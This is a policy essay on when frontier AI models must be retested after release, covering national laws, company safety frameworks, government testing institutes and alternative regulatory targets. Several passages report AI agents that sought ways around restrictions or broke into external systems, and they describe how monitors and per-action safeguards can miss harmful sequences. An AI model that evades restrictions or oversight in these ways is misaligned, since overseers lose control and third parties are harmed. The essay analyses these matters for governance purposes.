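The 2024 guidance for China's assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This measures what a service writes in reply to a question, so an agent could become far better at attacking networks without its score changing. A Western regulator could borrow China's triggers for a new assessment but would need different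 tests to detect such changes.

### Australia's proposal

Australia had no such law in 2026 but was writing one. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a July media release, the Prime Minister announced national standards for AI. The plans became more specific after an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September. One of its agents had entered an Australian health department website on June 18 and accessed public and non-public files connected with Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

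On November 10 the government said it would legislate for mandatory protections and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for developers of the most advanced models:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
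- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The announcement did not include a draft bill, a threshold for coverage or a start date. Legislation will probably reach Parliament early in 2027, according to Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation*.

Australia's proposed duty to report incidents looks broader than the American ones. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, companies would have to report "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with their intentions. The Prime Minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so the breach would fall far below the American thresholds for harm, but Australia wants such incidents reported quickly. A government review also recommended that ministers consider making it a crime for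 companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Such an offence could indirectly encourage reassessment, since a company that ignored a dangerous new harness would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

Whether developers will have to reassess released models depends on the drafting, because "identify and manage serious risks" could mean a single assessment at release or a continuing duty. An October speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, suggests the second. *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language report of the speech, says he wants to regulate the quality of a company's process for managing risk, as workplace safety law does. He argued that voluntary codes are too weak under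 competitive pressure and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. Under workplace safety law, an employer normally has to reassess the risks when a machine changes. If Australia also copies that requirement, its law could cover a new harness without mentioning harnesses explicitly.

### How much to require after release

Charlton's point about detailed rules is also the main American argument for light duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

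Cost is a reasonable concern if every reassessment has to be thorough. Suppose a developer sells five models and fully assesses each one every three months. If each assessment takes 20 business days, the company would need 400 business days of testing a year, enough to require two full-time teams. At $2 million each, the 20 assessments would cost $40 million, or 8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a smaller developer might drop useful older models to avoid the cost.

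Vague triggers may also work worse in the United States than in the EU. The AI Office can question a provider and run its own tests before it decides whether a change was material. The three states rely on their attorneys general, who would have to persuade a court that a company should have recognised a particular harness as important. Legislators could reasonably fear that such a rule would lead to many lawsuits without producing much testing. Many of the tests would also find nothing, because some harnesses barely improve a model.

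Critics think California's SB 53 requires too little. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement with them. It calls the result "foundational but limited". The score depends on which principles are chosen, and a law meant as a first step would probably score poorly on any such list.

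Missing evidence is the weakest argument for light duties, because these laws will do little to supply it. Under them, states collect information when a model is released and when something has gone badly wrong. If a model becomes much more capable in between and no disaster follows, the states will usually not find out. In five years, legislators could still be saying that they lack the evidence to require more.

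A state could avoid most of the cost by reviving SB 1047's yearly statement in a shorter form, in which the developer reports whether new tools, harnesses or larger token budgets have changed its original test results. Companies that signed the EU's Code already have to watch for such changes and could reuse much of that work, so the extra burden would fall mainly on developers that haven't signed it, such as Meta.

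## When companies and government institutes test again

American state laws let developers decide when to retest a released model. But a state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so the promises in those frameworks matter more than they did when nobody could enforce them. The first versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks all gave figures for when the companies would repeat their tests. The companies have since replaced most of those figures with reporting dates or their own judgement.

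### Multiples of effective compute

The figures were mostly multiples of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains its next model with three times as much compute, and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9

The example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 set the strictest multiple, requiring new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used a factor of 4, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a factor of 6. If effective compute grew steadily by a factor of 9 a year, developers would reach these multiples about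 every 4, 8 and 10 months.

A released snapshot never reaches any of these multiples, because nobody is training it any more. The multiples determined when to test the next model, while the time limits mattered more for models already in use. Anthropic also repeated its tests after three months of accumulated post-training enhancements, and Google DeepMind aimed to do so after three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI set no time limit but promised to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after training.

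Anthropic kept its three-month limit for about a year. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the limit to six months. The review shows that Anthropic was repeating its tests on a schedule, though it doesn't name the model.

Anthropic doubled the interval between tests because the short interval made teams test often at the expense of testing well. This was a better reason than having missed a deadline by three days. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer because it couldn't predict confidently how large a buffer should be. A hurried test that underestimates a model is of little use,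 but the longer interval means a dangerous harness could circulate for twice as long before Anthropic has to look at it.

### The triggers in force in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version contains neither the multiple nor the six-month limit on enhancements. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must describe the evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, though Anthropic can analyse similar models together.

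This gives older models a regular review, which they never got under the multiples. But the policy doesn't require new tests of every model for every report. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the risks, and it could still decide that last year's results for an old model are good enough.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, or if it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from misbehaviour or from automating AI research. Neither condition covers a new tool, a new harness or an outside discovery that makes an existing model more dangerous. If a harness appeared the day after one report's cut-off date, almost seven months could pass before the next report dealt with it.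 Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code, which may require it to act sooner.

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of Anthropic reassessing a released model. The reassessment came after Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it was prompted by a US government order rather than a trigger in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's rules depend more on what the company changes. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a significant change to how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature or permission to fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier assessment "no longer reasonably applicable". Giving a released model control of a computer could therefore require a new assessment. An internal committee,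 the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI clearly rejects the assumption that a model is a fixed artifact, treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also promises to follow new elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". But this promise to improve its tests doesn't oblige OpenAI to run the improved tests on models it has already released, even when an outsider builds a new harness for one.

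In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. As the EU's Code requires, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. But the framework says only that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment. This is the framework that California can enforce, and an attorney general could hardly fine OpenAI for skipping an assessment that the framework makes optional.

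Google DeepMind has made similar changes. Its second framework, from February 2025, dropped the factor of 6 and the three months, and says instead that the company intends to test its most powerful models regularly. The third, from September 2025, provides for another risk assessment when a later version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This covers Google's own updates but not a harness that someone else publishes, because the harness is not a later version of the model.

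| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | New tool from the developer | New harness from an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or three months of enhancements | At the next round of tests | At the next round of tests |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of enhancements | At the next round of tests | At the next round of tests |
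| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model | In the next Risk Report | In the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, an algorithmic breakthrough, or any non-trivial change in capability | If the gain is non-trivial | Arguably the same |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new or changed deployment that might reach a danger level | If the change is significant | No explicit duty |
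| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | If it counts as a later version | No explicit duty |

In the earlier example, an outsider's harness pushed a released model past its provider's alarm level. Under Anthropic's policy, the model would come up for review within months. The other two companies' frameworks would leave more to the judgement of staff who noticed the harness. All three may well react faster than they have promised, but outsiders can't count on that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the leading companies' frameworks have become fuller but still have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent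 audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### A model that OpenAI paused before release

The frameworks also changed because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its staff can use, and OpenAI's framework has covered important internal agents since 2025.

OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored what the model did. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the model soon misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

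The tests had missed this partly because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways around it. It was also worse at remembering its instructions late in a long job. A test lasting a few minutes could not have found either problem. Many tests had been even shorter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that testers often treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would.

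The safeguards had a similar weakness, because many of them checked one action at a time. Each step in a long job can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The attackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 had exploited the same weakness. In OpenAI's case, the model found the gaps between the checks without an attacker's involvement.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, knew of no serious attempt to get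 around the safeguards that had succeeded.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI published no detection rate, and the replay used situations that the company already knew about. The user also decides whether to continue after an alert, and is usually the person who wants the job finished. Still, OpenAI could pause the model while it was still in internal use, fix some of its faults and test it again. After a public release, it would have had to do this with millions of customers depending on the model.

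That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that monitoring staff use wasn't enough because testing itself could cause harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run where a model used tools. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and extended the monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

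Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert several teams. OpenAI expects the teams to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This gives companies a financial reason to monitor only the models and tasks they already consider dangerous, but the Hugging Face attack came from work that OpenAI had considered less risky.

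A developer now has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, to test with access to tools, to give to its own staff, or to release, and later whether to add a feature or keep the model in service. In August OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

### What the government institutes test

A company that retests its own model also decides what the result means. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, can provide a second opinion. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's purpose as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute has been building its team of testers since November 2023.

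Both institutes concentrate on a few dangerous fields. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that CAISI tested one leading developer's model for its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and also tested its safeguards. The British institute covered the same fields and tried to break through the safeguards. Such tests can show both what a model could do for an attacker and how hard the attacker would have to work to get that help.

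It is harder to find out how much time the institutes get for testing than how much private evaluators get, since some private evaluators have published their conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, the nonprofit that also reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its tests. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, which is also the period given in the EU's Code as suitable for most tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

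American government testers can have up to 30 days with a model under the voluntary scheme of June 2026. More time wouldn't solve every problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often also have limited access to the model and limited information about it. An evaluator who has a month with only the public version may spend much of that time getting past the model's refusals.

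The British institute tests models again after release, though its published work suggests that it does so for research and not on a fixed schedule. Its hacking tests with larger token budgets included models already on the market, and it published results for the released checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic's partners received it. Anyone can test a public model without the developer's permission, so the institutes could retest one whenever an important new harness appeared. They would still need the developer's help to test a version with fewer safeguards.

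If such a test finds a serious problem, neither institute can order the developer to fix it or withdraw the model. They can publish the finding or warn the developer and their own governments, but whether that works depends on how companies respond.

### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, contains the most systematic evidence on this. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

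Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response in which the company described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%).

Companies may still have acted on some of that 86% of warnings. A developer may fix a jailbreak quietly, or fix it in the next model without crediting the person who found it. It may also have good security reasons for not describing a new safeguard. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet repair from no repair, and the evaluator can't check whether an unannounced repair worked. The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about how safe the models became.

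Governments took binding public action even less often. The researchers documented that policymakers had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action. By comparison, oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and transport have formal procedures for access, repairs and follow-up inspections. Belfer Center researchers recommend similar procedures for AI. A follow-up inspection would be especially useful for a model in service, because the evaluator could repeat the original test on the repaired version and also try the latest harness.

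### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

After the summer's break-ins, companies offered outsiders more access. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. NPR describes this as the first partnership of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement.

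Embedded evaluators could avoid several problems that visiting testers face. They wouldn't have to squeeze their work into the last week before a launch, and they might see the developer's data on how customers use a released model. If staff learned of a powerful new harness and decided not to test it, the evaluators could ask why. But access doesn't oblige anyone to retest, and the announced arrangement has no known schedule for reviewing models already in service.

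Accenture's independence is also open to question, because another part of the firm works with Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt its AI tools. Neither company addressed this in its press release. Anthropic's own policy says that an organisation reviewing its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company and should have incentives to be candid. The same reasoning applies to embedded evaluators, although the policy's rules for reviewers don't formally cover them.

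Conflicts of interest are common in such a small field. METR, for example, has disclosed that AI companies give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It accepts no other compensation from AI companies. A large consulting firm may depend less on any one AI company than a small nonprofit does, but it also has more outside business to protect.

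On September 29, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge to monitor capabilities could cover models already in use. But the auditor would assess a company's safety practices, so a company could do well in an audit even if no one had retested a particular model. The pledges, as NPR reports them, don't specify how often to test models or what findings would require a new assessment.

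By December 2026, Anthropic had named its embedded evaluator, but neither an assessment by Accenture's team nor an audit under the accord appears to have been published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that evaluators will keep accepting poor terms until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how thorough they must be. Illinois's yearly audit will partly meet those conditions from 2028, but it won't lead to any retests beyond those a company has promised in its own framework.

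## Regulating systems, companies, agents or computing services instead

Most of the retests described so far depend on the company that trained the model. But a better harness may come from a firm that has never trained a model, and the model's developer may not hear of it for months. Governments could therefore put duties on large AI companies as a whole, on firms that build systems from other companies' models, on people who run agents, or on cloud companies that rent out computing power. Goemans and colleagues examine all four options and want them to supplement rules on models rather than replace them.

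### Large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating companies. In July 2025 they proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to a developer based on the size of its research effort, regardless of its models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

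Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, nothing it does later will normally make them more dangerous, so a regulator can approve one drug at a time. But a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own procedures, so American law largely regulates the bank itself.

When capabilities grow after release, the main advantage of regulating companies is that nobody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had discovered major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capabilities. Because it would have to report a substantial gain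 whatever it called the change, this approach would avoid the dispute over what counts as a "substantially modified version" under California's SB 53.

A rule on companies can also cover dangers that arise from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with it. Each might pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives a more mundane reason to regulate developers or "model families". Two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and putting both through the same requirements is often wasted effort.

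Spending is a crude sign of danger, but a law that applied only to companies whose models had shown dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists other possible triggers, including the number of employees, the cost of training and the number of commercial users. A threshold based on users would at least reflect wider access.

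California, New York and Illinois already use a trigger that combines training compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mix a possible intermediate step. Under their own proposal, a start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would face the full rules, rather than only the lighter duties it would have under the state laws.

A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

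Open weights are a harder problem, and the comparison with banking doesn't apply to them. A company that publishes its weights has shipped a product, as a drug company does, but other people can make this product more capable. A draft statute by Ball lists open-weight release as one way of distributing a model, so a law based on it could set separate duties for such releases. Once the weights are public, though, the developer can report a new danger but can't remove it.

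The proposal also leaves out small firms that build strong harnesses. A ten-person firm with a budget of $3 million spends 0.3% of the threshold, and even that might not count, because the sample wording covers work to develop or train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, for which they "do not have any very good answer". Governments could restrict who possesses powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

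Goemans and colleagues add that strict entry requirements, such as licences, could protect established companies from competition, and that companies may respond to rules about their internal procedures by producing paperwork. A firm could have a risk committee, a reporting line and a written policy on new harnesses without ever testing a new harness.

### Firms that build on other companies' models

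A rule on systems would apply directly to the ten-person firm. Goemans and colleagues think such a rule makes sense where a system is significantly more capable than the model inside it, as a third-party coding agent might be. The firm would test the whole system and add safeguards, much as many model developers do now. The original developer would help by explaining what its own tests had and hadn't covered. Such a rule could catch gains from tools and harnesses early, because the people who build a harness are usually the first to learn what it can do.

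Regulators would struggle to find the few builders whose systems advance what AI can do. Most systems built on existing models are ordinary products, such as language tutors and customer-service agents. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Neither figure includes harnesses that people keep private.

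A law could use some easily visible sign to narrow the search. The table draws on the paper's longer list of possible signs.

| Sign | Why a regulator might use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's revenue or number of employees | Easy to check, and spares small firms | A small firm with a dangerous system |
| Compute or data used for fine-tuning | Fairly easy to measure | Gains from a harness alone, and cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
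| Fine-tuning on data about weapons | Points to a specific danger | Harnesses, and data that is hard to tell from ordinary biology |
| A large rise in the cost of each use | Elaborate harnesses often use more computation | Gains that need little extra computation |
| Much better test results | Closely related to what the system can do | Any ability that nobody has tested |

Better test results are the most informative sign, but they are available only after someone has built and tested the system. The paper therefore combines several signs. The rules would cover a firm only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reason to think its changes might create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer or a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields.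 The firm would then have to register with the regulator and show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added adequate safeguards.

The paper, co-written by Markus Anderljung, who also led the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers. Firms that modify models would face direct duties only if modified models caused enough harm. Waiting makes sense for a rule that could burden thousands of start-ups. But the paper also notes that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, so regulators might not have the evidence to justify the rule even if the harm were growing.

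Aviation has a stricter version of the same idea. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, and has to show that the whole aircraft is still safe with them. Minor changes have much lighter requirements. This arrangement relies on every aircraft already having a certificate, and AI models don't have one.

A law that covered AI systems by their use, whether or not they were unusually capable, could easily become too broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required impact assessments from companies that used AI in ways that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a company might have had to write one because it advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such an assessment would not show whether a new harness could break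 into a network.

Governments can supervise the AI systems they buy without having to search for them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes rules from the White House budget office that require US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic working conditions before they use it, and to monitor it for changes afterwards. Agencies also can't sign contracts that prevent the required tests. One prominent law school nearly bought an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The required monitoring could reveal that an update had changed how an agency's system worked, but the rules don't apply to products that only private customers buy. They also mainly concern whether a system does its job safely and well, so a dangerous ability unrelated to that job could go unnoticed.

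### People who run agents

Rules on agents would apply to whoever gives an AI system a job and the means to do it. An operator might have to limit what an agent can access and which actions it can take without approval. The agent that checks suppliers' safety certificates, for instance, could have permission to read the public register but not to cancel a contract. Such a limit doesn't depend on a correct estimate of the model's abilities. If a better harness makes the agent more capable, it still can't cancel a contract unless it finds a way around the restriction.

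Goemans and colleagues also discuss unique identifiers for agents and common rules for how agents communicate. If an agent damaged a website, its identifier could lead investigators to the operator. The researchers want tests in which many agents work together, since agents that behave well alone may collude or fail to coordinate in a group. Such tests would address capability gains from large groups of agents, which a test of one model can't measure.

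Agent identifiers are much less useful against someone who means harm. A criminal who runs an open-weight model in a private harness can leave the identifier out or copy someone else's. Websites could refuse agents without a valid identifier, but they would first have to distinguish agents from people and ordinary software. An identifier also shows only who operates an agent, so it wouldn't reveal a gain in capability until the agent had done something suspicious.

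### Cloud companies

Many people who want to run a large model, or thousands of copies of a small one, rent the computers. The cloud company could check who they are, or monitor what they run for signs of misuse or unusual amounts of computation. EU law already places similar duties on sellers of ingredients for explosives, who must verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

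These checks are aimed mainly at gains from inference compute. They could also reach open-weight models, which the original developer can't monitor, as long as people run them on rented machines. But Goemans and colleagues concede that each kind of check has serious problems:

- Critics have argued that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with other rules, such as those on privacy.
- If the cloud company hosts the model, it could keep and inspect records only when an accurate classifier detects a specific kind of misuse. Customers who rent bare machines, or whose work is highly confidential, are harder to monitor. Checking their work might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the cloud company while its machines process it. Even then, monitoring on the necessary scale may not be legally or commercially possible.
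- Heavy use of computation may not stand out. At the average price in AISI's hacking tests, a thousand attempts of up to 50 million tokens each would cost about $10,000, which is hardly a suspicious bill for a business.

Combining the signals would give the cloud company better grounds to inspect a small part of the records if a classifier detected possible work on an attack, computation rose sharply at the same time, and the customer had no verified reason for either. The verified reason matters because a legitimate security firm would produce the first two signals every day. An attacker could still divide the work among several cloud companies, each of which might see too little to act on, or buy a machine to run a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one high-end chip.

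### The case for keeping rules on models

There are good reasons to think governments could get most of the benefit by supervising the best models, which would make these alternatives less important. A harness can use only what the weights make possible. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. In ARC Prize's puzzle games, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score more than the better harness did. If developers keep models like Astra away from attackers, the attackers will be able to do less, even with an excellent harness.

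Model developers are also far fewer and easier to find than harness builders, as the 2023 white paper argued. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that developers carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. These runs take so much hardware and energy that regulators can track who is planning them, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Regulators can also use the amount of hardware and energy to predict roughly how large an advance the next model will be, but no comparable method exists for predicting what 18,000 organisations will build on a model.

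Compute thresholds are arbitrary. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's draft report, compares them to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is also arbitrary. Governments set such limits anyway and can update them.

The alternatives are mostly untried. A regulator with few technical experts might supervise models well but do a poor job if it had to cover companies, systems, agents and cloud services. Rules on models can also adapt, as the EU's Code did when it required developers to consider tools, harnesses and inference compute. Testing an open-weight model before release has an advantage over any later rule, because one company still controls every copy.

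Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model limits what a system can do, but reply that more people may reach a dangerous level of capability even if that limit doesn't change. Suppose an attack becomes practical at a score of 60 on some test. The best closed model scores 80 and an open-weight model scores 45. A new harness then raises the open-weight model's score by 20 points to 65. The highest available score is still 80, but attackers now need only a suitable computer and the harness, instead of an account with a company that can monitor and ban them.

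This is a good argument for adding rules, but it doesn't reduce the value of testing the best models before release. Three states already put duties on large AI companies, and federal agencies must test some of the systems they buy, so the complaint that the alternatives are untried is partly out of date. Lack of experience with the other options is a reason to start with small trials. Goemans and colleagues argue that governments will have nothing ready to use if they wait until rules on models have clearly failed.

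Several people in this debate work for companies with an interest in the outcome. The Goemans paper lists Google DeepMind as the affiliation of nine of its eleven authors. Ball was due to join OpenAI on July 6, 2026, a year after his paper with Ramakrishnan, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He was to work on the company's frontier AI policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Later that month he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. The claim suits OpenAI, which competes with such models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

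These interests don't clearly favour one set of rules. Duties on system builders and cloud companies would move some responsibility away from model developers, but Google is also a large cloud company. A spending threshold would put the burden on OpenAI and spare its smallest rivals. Both papers describe serious weaknesses in their own proposals, which makes them more credible than a simple defence of an employer.

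### A small firm and a year-old model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a simulated network attack. In month 12, a ten-person security firm builds a harness that raises the rate to 60%. In month 14, the firm starts selling the harness to companies for testing their own defences. In month 16, a former employee posts it online, and in month 17 criminals use it on their own machines to break into a hospital.

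| Rule | Who might notice | Earliest point | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at release | The developer | At release, if its testers tried a comparable harness | Keep the weights private |
| EU Code, if it applies to this developer and model | The developer | Month 14, if it follows such products; otherwise probably month 16 | Reassess the model and warn people |
| Rule on large companies | The developer, if it spends enough | When it learns of the harness; it may not report this until its next regular disclosure | Inform the government |
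| Rule on systems | The security firm | Month 12, when it tests the harness | Register, add safeguards and screen its customers |
| Government purchasing rules | An agency that wants to buy the product | During the agency's tests, from month 14 | Refuse the product or limit its use |
| Agent identifiers | Networks that the agents contact | Month 14 for honest customers; perhaps never for the criminals | Block the agents or trace their operator |
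| Cloud checks | The cloud company, if the firm rents computers | Month 12, if the firm's tests look unusual | Question the firm or inspect some records |
| Liability law | A court | After the attack in month 17 | Award damages |

Only the rule on systems puts a duty on the people who know about the gain two months before the first sale, but it could easily fail. Under the proposal in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, the firm would have no duties if the original model was too small to be regulated, as a year-old open-weight model might well be. The firm could also decide that a product for defenders posed no unacceptable risk.

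A regulator could avoid some of these problems by starting from the product. Goemans and colleagues say testing by system builders is especially important in coding, AI research and cybersecurity, which they consider critical areas. Firms that sell tools for attacking networks usually advertise them, so a regulator could find many of these firms through their marketing and ask for test results, whichever model the tools use. This would still miss a criminal group that built its harness in secret.

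From month 16, the weights and the harness are public, and nobody can withdraw either. Governments and companies can then only make attacks less damaging. If dangerous abilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including the use of frontier models for defence. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, which may make it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. The hospital would need repaired software and backups that the attackers couldn't reach, which would help against an attack with any model.
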